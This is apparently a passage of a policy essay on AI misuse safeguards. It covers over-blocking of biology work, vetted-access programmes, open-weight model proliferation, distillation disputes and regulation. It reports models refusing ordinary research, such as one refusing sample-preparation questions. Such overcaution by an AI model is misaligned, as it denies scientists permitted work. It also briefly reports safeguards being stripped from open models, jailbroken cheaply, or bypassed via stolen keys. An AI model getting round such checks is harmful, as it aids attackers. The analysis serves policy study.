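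A third reply, that making attacks harder is enough, holds better for individuals than for governments, as with refusals. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) summarises a policy analysis which found that cutting off information and materials may block a lone attacker, but that other countries mostly have to rely on deterrence against a state programme.

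The missile builders in Yemen show how a persistent group can keep going despite safeguards. Claude's safeguards blocked many but not all of their requests. They test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and came back within hours to ask Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic banned them, but found evidence that they had already built simulation tools that work without Claude.

### What over-blocking costs

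Anthropic blocked almost all biology questions at Fable 5's launch so that people in other fields could use the model sooner. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI found refusal rates of nearly 100% in biology and cybersecurity. In August, Anthropic still limited researchers in biology and chemistry to its less capable Opus models.

Even the Opus models blocked some ordinary work. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) describes a test that asked models about preparing patients' samples for genetic analysis. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, while the older Opus 5 and every open-weight model in the test answered. Joshua Quick, a molecular biologist, scored the answers and gave Opus 5 75%. The best answers, which he gave 85%, came from the open-weight models Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and DeepSeek's cost five cents.

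A test with one question and one judge can't establish which model is best, but it does show that over-blocking causes a harm besides lost time. A scientist who switches to an open-weight model gets an answer from a system that may have no monitoring. If many do this, the companies with the strictest safeguards will see less of the research they are trying to monitor.

OpenAI also acknowledges, in *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers" doing beneficial work. The programme grew out of the safeguards OpenAI introduced with ChatGPT agent in 2025. Concern about over-blocking goes back at least to the days of GPT-4, when Clifford suggested that some safeguards might not be worth the burden on users, because the models of the time could do so little harm.

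Safeguards now seem to hinder legitimate work mainly in a few fields. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* compares the restricted Mythos 5.2 with Fable 5.2, the same model with the public safeguards. On a test of scientific research by AI agents, Mythos scored 75.3% and Fable 74.6%. The safeguards may still make the public model useless to a virologist, even if a physicist never notices them.

Nobody seems to have measured the total cost in delayed research, but a rough calculation shows what would justify it. Suppose, with invented figures, that strict biological safeguards cost $500 million a year in lost work and that an engineered pandemic would cost $10 trillion:

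$500 million ÷ $10 trillion = 0.005%, or 1 in 20,000

The safeguards would be worth their cost if they lowered the yearly chance of such a pandemic by more than that. If they prevented cyberattacks costing $1 billion each, they would have to stop one every two years to justify their cost. Strict blocking is therefore easier to justify in biology than in most security work. The true cost could be much higher, because the calculation leaves out the chance that the lost research would have produced a vaccine or a cure.

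### Who gets vetted access

Companies' main answer to over-blocking is to loosen safeguards for people whose identity and purpose they have checked. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) states that access "should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards." Vetting provides some of the context that, under the second premise, a request lacks.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three levels of access for security work:

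| Level | Work allowed | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defense | Investigating attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised test attacks and tools for them | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized | Authorised test attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

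An individual needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A company gives its legal name, address and registration number. Anthropic checks purpose by asking every applicant to describe their security work. At the Red Team level it also asks for proof, such as professional certificates, published research or a redacted report from an earlier test. In-house teams must confirm that someone with authority over the target systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic reviews applications for the Specialized level together with the US government.

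Approval doesn't remove every limit. At all three levels, Anthropic forbids extortion, physical damage, election interference and any request that states a malicious purpose. It normally keeps users' data to look for misuse. It may also turn down an organisation if a government could force that organisation to share its access, or if the organisation's main customers are military, intelligence or police agencies.

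OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak, has two levels, Blue and Red. OpenAI says individuals need a physical security key to log in. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that they also go through a government ID check and the kind of "know your customer" screening that banks use. Blue users get fewer refusals from some GPT-6 models, but GPT-6 Astra keeps its standard safeguards unless the user has Red access.

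Biology has stricter rules about who can apply. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* is open only to organisations, and the proposed research must fit the organisation's mission. Approved uses include vaccine development. Even for institutions in its special access programme, OpenAI blocks answers associated with making weapons. Anthropic offers Mythos 5.2 to life scientists through its own verification programme.

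Approval can be quick for an established professional. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, describes a researcher whom Anthropic's safeguards blocked in the morning and the company approved three hours later. The newsletter suggests that public work tied to a specific organisation, such as published findings or conference talks, counted most. This is a sensible test of legitimacy, but it favours people with a reputation over students and newcomers.

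### Insiders, impostors and stolen accounts

Vetting cannot reveal what an approved person will do later. If the FBI was right about the 2001 anthrax letters, the sender was a government scientist who would probably have passed most such checks. OpenAI therefore asks biology customers to confirm that they have controls against insider threats, and requires them to report any suspected misuse within 24 hours.

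A sincere applicant can also be wrong about what the work is for. Anthropic points out that most researchers in the Soviet programme Biopreparat believed they were doing basic or defensive science. They could have described their research honestly while helping to build a weapon.

Impostors are a more familiar problem. The chikungunya application hid a military connection, and a state can give such a project a real laboratory and address. Verification can also fail for technical reasons. OpenAI found a fault in its process, withdrew Daybreak Blue access from the affected users and asked them to reapply.

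A thief can skip the checks by taking over an approved account. In one of the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in September, extortionists stole a company's AI key, a code that lets software use a model, and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Anthropic now requires vetted security users to replace such keys at least every seven days. On that schedule, the stolen key would have worked for at most a week. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will also stop allowing long-lived keys at the Defense level.

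Vetting probably keeps most attackers away from the strongest abilities, but anyone who gets through has fewer safeguards to overcome than a member of the public. Vetting also shuts out some honest people, such as biologists without an institution and security researchers in countries where Daybreak is unavailable. These people and the impostors whom the companies turn away can still use open-weight models.

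## Why one developer or country cannot remove a capability from the world

A company can block a capability in its own product, but people can still get it if anyone else offers a model that has it. X restricted Grok's undressing feature within weeks, for example, but nudifier sites kept operating.

Dangerous capabilities remain available because some developers publish their models' weights, others run services with weaker rules, and people copy or steal models that companies meant to control. Falling training costs also make these capabilities harder to remove. The computing used to train OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic offered similar performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, an estimated 29 organisations had trained models with more computing than GPT-3.

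### Copies that nobody can recall

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, deleting the original file does not remove the copies people have already downloaded. Even weights released to a limited group can become public. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model only to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them on a public forum.

Users can also change the models they download. According to an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy, people can probably remove the safeguards from every open-weight model, which could make a dangerous release catastrophically irreversible. Users may not need to remove the safeguards themselves. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper (2025) counted about 7,000 models on Hugging Face that people had fine-tuned specifically to lack safeguards. Tamper resistance makes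 it harder to restore knowledge that a developer has removed, but most open models already contain that knowledge.

Running the largest models is harder than downloading them. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechInformed. Even if someone compressed each parameter to half a byte, the model would need a lot of memory:

2.8 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1,400 gigabytes

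An ordinary laptop has 16 or 32 gigabytes of memory, too little to run the larger open models. Most lone attackers would therefore have to rent computers or use a company that hosts the model, and that company could filter requests and keep records. But an attacker can try another host if one refuses, and smaller open models run on a home computer.

### How far open models trail

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates that, as of October 2026, open-weight models trail closed models by six to seven months in cyber abilities. For general ability, Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January. In April, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. The gap looked smaller by June, when CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese model roughly matched a closed model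 from six months earlier in general ability and one from four months earlier on cyber tasks.

A lag in months can hide large differences between tasks. Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together, including on the 32-step attack on a simulated office network that Claude Mythos Preview had been the first to complete in April. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives these results:

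| Test | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average step reached in the 32-step attack | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks on the network | 1 of 10 | Up to 7 of 10 |
| Browser flaws exploited at the most severe level | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |

Less than four months after Mythos Preview, an open-weight model could occasionally complete the same attack. But it could not exploit any of the browser flaws at the most severe level, where the best closed models succeeded about half the time.

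OpenAI classed GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical in September 2026. If the lag of six to seven months holds, an open-weight model could match its cyber abilities by about April 2027, though the browser results suggest that the hardest abilities might take longer. Models behind the frontier can also be dangerous. Epoch AI reports that GLM 5.3, a later Z.ai model, produced working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser from fixes that had been published but had not yet reached users. Each attack cost about $1,000.

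### Rivals with weaker safeguards

Government tests of Chinese open-weight models have mostly found weak refusals. According to Just Security, one DeepSeek model never refused when CAISI asked it to help with hacking or online fraud. CAISI called GLM-5.2's safeguards mixed and found that they let the model help develop attacks on software. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting such work either.

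These results matter most for people who use an unmodified model, because the original refusals make little difference to someone willing to download an altered version. The tests don't show that weak safeguards are peculiar to China or to open models. FAR.AI needed only $58 to defeat the safeguards of Grok 4.5, a closed American model.

### The dispute over distillation

A rival can also learn from a closed model without seeing its weights. In *distillation*, a developer sends a stronger model many requests, saves the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using distillation to build competing models.

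In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distill Claude through more than 16 million exchanges. It attributed about 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Each account averaged fewer than 700 exchanges, which a busy programmer could reach in a few months, so a company has to find the accounts that are working together. Distillation was the only kind of misuse in Anthropic's September survey that involved a Fable- or Mythos-class model.

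The US and Chinese governments have since taken up the dispute. On 8 September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). In talks in July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

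The Chinese officials are right that distillation is a standard technique, but that doesn't answer the complaint about fraudulent accounts. For misuse, the more important question is how much of Chinese developers' progress depends on distillation. Better detection could lengthen their lag considerably if most of it does, but would gain little time if they rely mainly on their own research.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's answers, may explain why Kimi K3 is weak at cyber tasks. The classifiers on American models block much advanced hacking, so a model distilled from them would have fewer examples to learn from. If so, these filters slow the spread of dangerous abilities as well as stopping individual users. But Moonshot, which developed Kimi K3, may have put less effort into hacking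 ability, and the public evidence doesn't show which explanation is right.

Someone who steals a model's weights gets all of the model's abilities, including the ones that the company's filters block.

### The case for publishing weights

Releasing models openly has large benefits. Much of the research on unlearning and tamper resistance was possible only because researchers could alter the models. Several companies can host the same open model and compete on price. A hospital can run one on its own computers without sending patients' records to anyone, and a government can use one without fearing that a foreign company will cut it off. Open models also help defenders left out of restricted releases like the one for Mythos, such as a small software firm searching its own code for flaws.

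Supporters of open release propose judging a release by its *marginal risk*, the risk it adds to what people can already do with closed models, search engines and other tools. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, sets out a test for this. Under this test, someone who thinks a release is dangerous should identify a specific threat, then establish how large it is without open models and how well existing defences deal with it. Only then can they show how much the release adds to the threat and how hard the addition would be to defend against. The paper found that most earlier studies of misuse had skipped some of these steps.

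This is the right comparison for one release, and it guards against blaming a model for repeating a library book. It works less well for a series of releases. Suppose each new open model raises the chance of a successful attack by 10% over the last, and regulators regard 10% as acceptable:

after ten releases: 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6 times the original risk

Every release would pass, even though together they more than double the risk. Regulators could avoid this by also comparing each model with a baseline from a fixed date, as some developers' frameworks do.

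The risk added by publishing a model also depends on how well closed models are protected. Publication adds little risk if anyone can get past the safeguards of an equally capable closed model for $58, but a lot if doing so takes experts days of work. So as closed models' safeguards improve, it becomes harder to argue that an open model of the same ability is safe to release.

*Beyond the binary*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, puts the burden of proof on the developer. It would allow open release of an advanced model only with credible evidence that the developer can mitigate the risks. The two approaches differ most when the evidence is unclear. A marginal-risk test that requires critics to prove the danger would then allow release, while the Centre's rule would prevent it. Waiting has drawbacks too, but a developer can still release a model later, whereas it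 cannot withdraw one after release. This is a stronger reason to hold back a model that might help cause a pandemic than one that might only help people write fake reviews.

Nathan Lambert, a supporter of open models who has long worked on them, has reconsidered their cyber risks. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), he describes the disclosure of serious software flaws in October as the moment when AI's cyber risks began to materialise. He also thinks the strain on incident responders may be a sign that the system is working, since more of them are repairing flaws. A wave of disclosures doesn't show whether open models caused it, or whether attackers or defenders found most of the flaws.

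Leicht's *Locked Down* warns that governments' security objections will not stop at open models. Officials who object that users can train out an open model's safeguards can also object that customers may distill or jailbreak a closed model, and that a spy may steal it. These are fair concerns, but to eliminate all of them, a government would have to stop companies from selling advanced AI to the public.

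### How a first major attack might happen

The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026, considers how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to an attack. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has already gone wrong and work backwards to the decisions that allowed it. Stephen Casper, who counted the altered models on Hugging Face, wrote the paper with colleagues including Antonia Juelich, who interviewed the former Boko Haram members.

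Casper and his colleagues count an attack as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. They took these thresholds from laws on frontier AI. An attack twenty times that size could still fall below OpenAI's threshold for severe harm.

The paper makes nine falsifiable predictions. In an interview, *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (Pazzanese, 2026), Casper says the attacker will probably use either an open-weight model or a closed one with poor safeguards. The altered models on Hugging Face make the first possibility plausible. The GAO's test supports the second, since all four closed chatbots the agency tried produced viable attack plans.

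This prediction is hard to prove wrong because, after an attack with a closed model, many people would call its safeguards poor just because they had failed. A fair test would require rating the safeguards before an attack, as FAR.AI's comparison does. An attack using one of the models that resisted FAR.AI's tools would then count against the prediction.

In a hypothetical case, a developer publishes a capable model after testing only its refusals. Somebody removes the refusals, and a hosting site carries the altered version. A government that could have tested the original has neither the staff nor the legal power to act. The developer's decision matters most because it is the only one that nobody can reverse. If the site removes the altered version, people who have it can post it elsewhere, but novices will find it harder to get. Pazzanese reports the paper's conclusion that there is still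 time, and that choices by companies and governments will largely determine the outcome.

### Why acting alone achieves little

A company that tightens its rules alone mostly sends people elsewhere. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 people want harmful help and five equally capable services each attract 200 of them. A service that restricts its model blocks everyone, but 90% of those blocked move to a service that doesn't:

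one service restricts: 980 people still get help

four services restrict: 920 people still get help

all five restrict: nobody does

If four of the five companies are careful, the number falls by only 8%. In reality, the last service may have a weaker model, so the people who switch to it get less help. That is the main benefit of safeguards on the best models, and it lasts about as long as the weaker model takes to catch up.

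The careful company also loses honest customers, such as biologists whose ordinary questions its filters block. Developers have planned for less careful rivals. OpenAI's 2025 framework, for example, allowed the company to relax its own requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, as long as it judged that doing so would not meaningfully raise the overall risk.

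Governments could impose the same rules on everyone in their own countries, but they need evidence of danger, and the best evidence is often too dangerous to publish. Anthropic withheld the exact agents in its biology cases, so outsiders can't judge how serious those cases were. Sceptics can then suspect a company of exaggerating what its product can do. Testing by a government body with expertise in classified subjects partly solves this, because the public then has to trust the testers' conclusion rather than the company's.

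Testers need the company's cooperation to examine a closed model, as Britain's AI Security Institute did to examine OpenAI's biological safeguards. They can study an open-weight model without permission once it is published, but by then it is too late to prevent the release. CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after Z.ai published the model. Testing also needs money, and an opinion article in The Progressive (2026) criticises early Trump administration proposals to cut the budget of NIST, CAISI's parent agency, by more than 40%.

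A model often harms countries other than those that profit from it. The former Boko Haram members used chatbots built by companies in the United States and China. They told Juelich that they had begun using AI years ago (*Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, 2026). Nigeria had little influence over those companies' safeguards. It also has much to gain from cheap open models, so a strict US or EU rule could take away something Nigerians value along with a danger. China has its own reasons to resist such a rule. Researchers cited in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* say open models are helping it catch up with the United States.

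### What the law can do about a dangerous model

The European Union has the clearest power over a model already on the market. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks, secure them against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and publishing the weights does not exempt it. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can test a model, ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But developers do not need the Commission's approval to release a model, and a recall order cannot remove copies on other people's computers. The ban on nudification tools covers only particular products and uses.

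American states mainly require transparency from AI developers. Under a California law in force since January 2026, large developers must publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The law lets the state fine them up to $1 million per violation but not block a release. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 that would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. New York has passed a law similar to California's, which takes effect in January 2027.

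The federal government relies largely on developers' cooperation. The Combating Terrorism Center describes an order of 2 June 2026 that provides for voluntary review of models before release. The Progressive notes that the Trump administration's policy framework of 20 March calls for federal law to override state AI laws. If Congress overrode those laws without adding duties of its own, American developers would have fewer obligations than they have now.

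Mythos led even officials and think tanks that normally oppose regulation to begin considering a requirement for approval before release (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026). A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress would have allowed the government to block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

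A court would protect companies from officials who block a model for political reasons or on thin evidence. But "imminent" is a very hard standard to meet when the risk depends on what unknown people will do with a model months later. Anthropic restricted Fable 5's biology abilities because it was no longer certain they were safe, and a government with the same evidence would probably have lost in court. A lower standard would make sense for open releases, because a court can order a company to change a hosted service but cannot recall published weights.

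China regulates what its own public can use. Under rules from 2023, a company that offers a generative AI service to the Chinese public must meet content requirements, and many services have to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities, who can order a service to stop. The rules exempt developers who don't offer a service to the public in China, so they were not designed to control what foreigners do with downloaded weights. The reviews focus heavily on political and other forbidden content, so a model can do well in them and still help with hacking.

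Just Security calls for the United States to go further and directly weaken China's AI developers. That might delay their next models, but it would not affect the weights they have already published. It would also make China less likely to cooperate on a shared release standard, which without China would not cover the makers of the strongest open models.

### Protecting the later steps

Because nobody can reliably stop a capability from spreading, several authors put more weight on defending against what an attacker does after using a model. Narayanan and Kapoor want most defences outside the model. Mehta and Hopkins concentrate on DNA suppliers, and Gronvall on vaccines and hospitals. The same approach includes controls on explosive precursors, prompt software repairs, phone calls to confirm large payments, and fail-safe reviews of nuclear command.

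These barriers work whichever model the attacker used, and several also work against people who use no AI. A country can build many of them without a rival's agreement. They still leave gaps, since a sexual deepfake does its harm with hardly any later step to block, and a foreign DNA supplier can ignore another country's rules. Safeguards on closed models are still useful because the barriers take time to build, and the delay before open models catch up provides some of that time.

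The lag between closed and open-weight models may not provide enough time to put other safeguards in place. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with limits on its biological abilities. If open-weight models trail it in biology by the average of four months, they would reach similar abilities by about October, a year before the new American rules on DNA orders take full effect.
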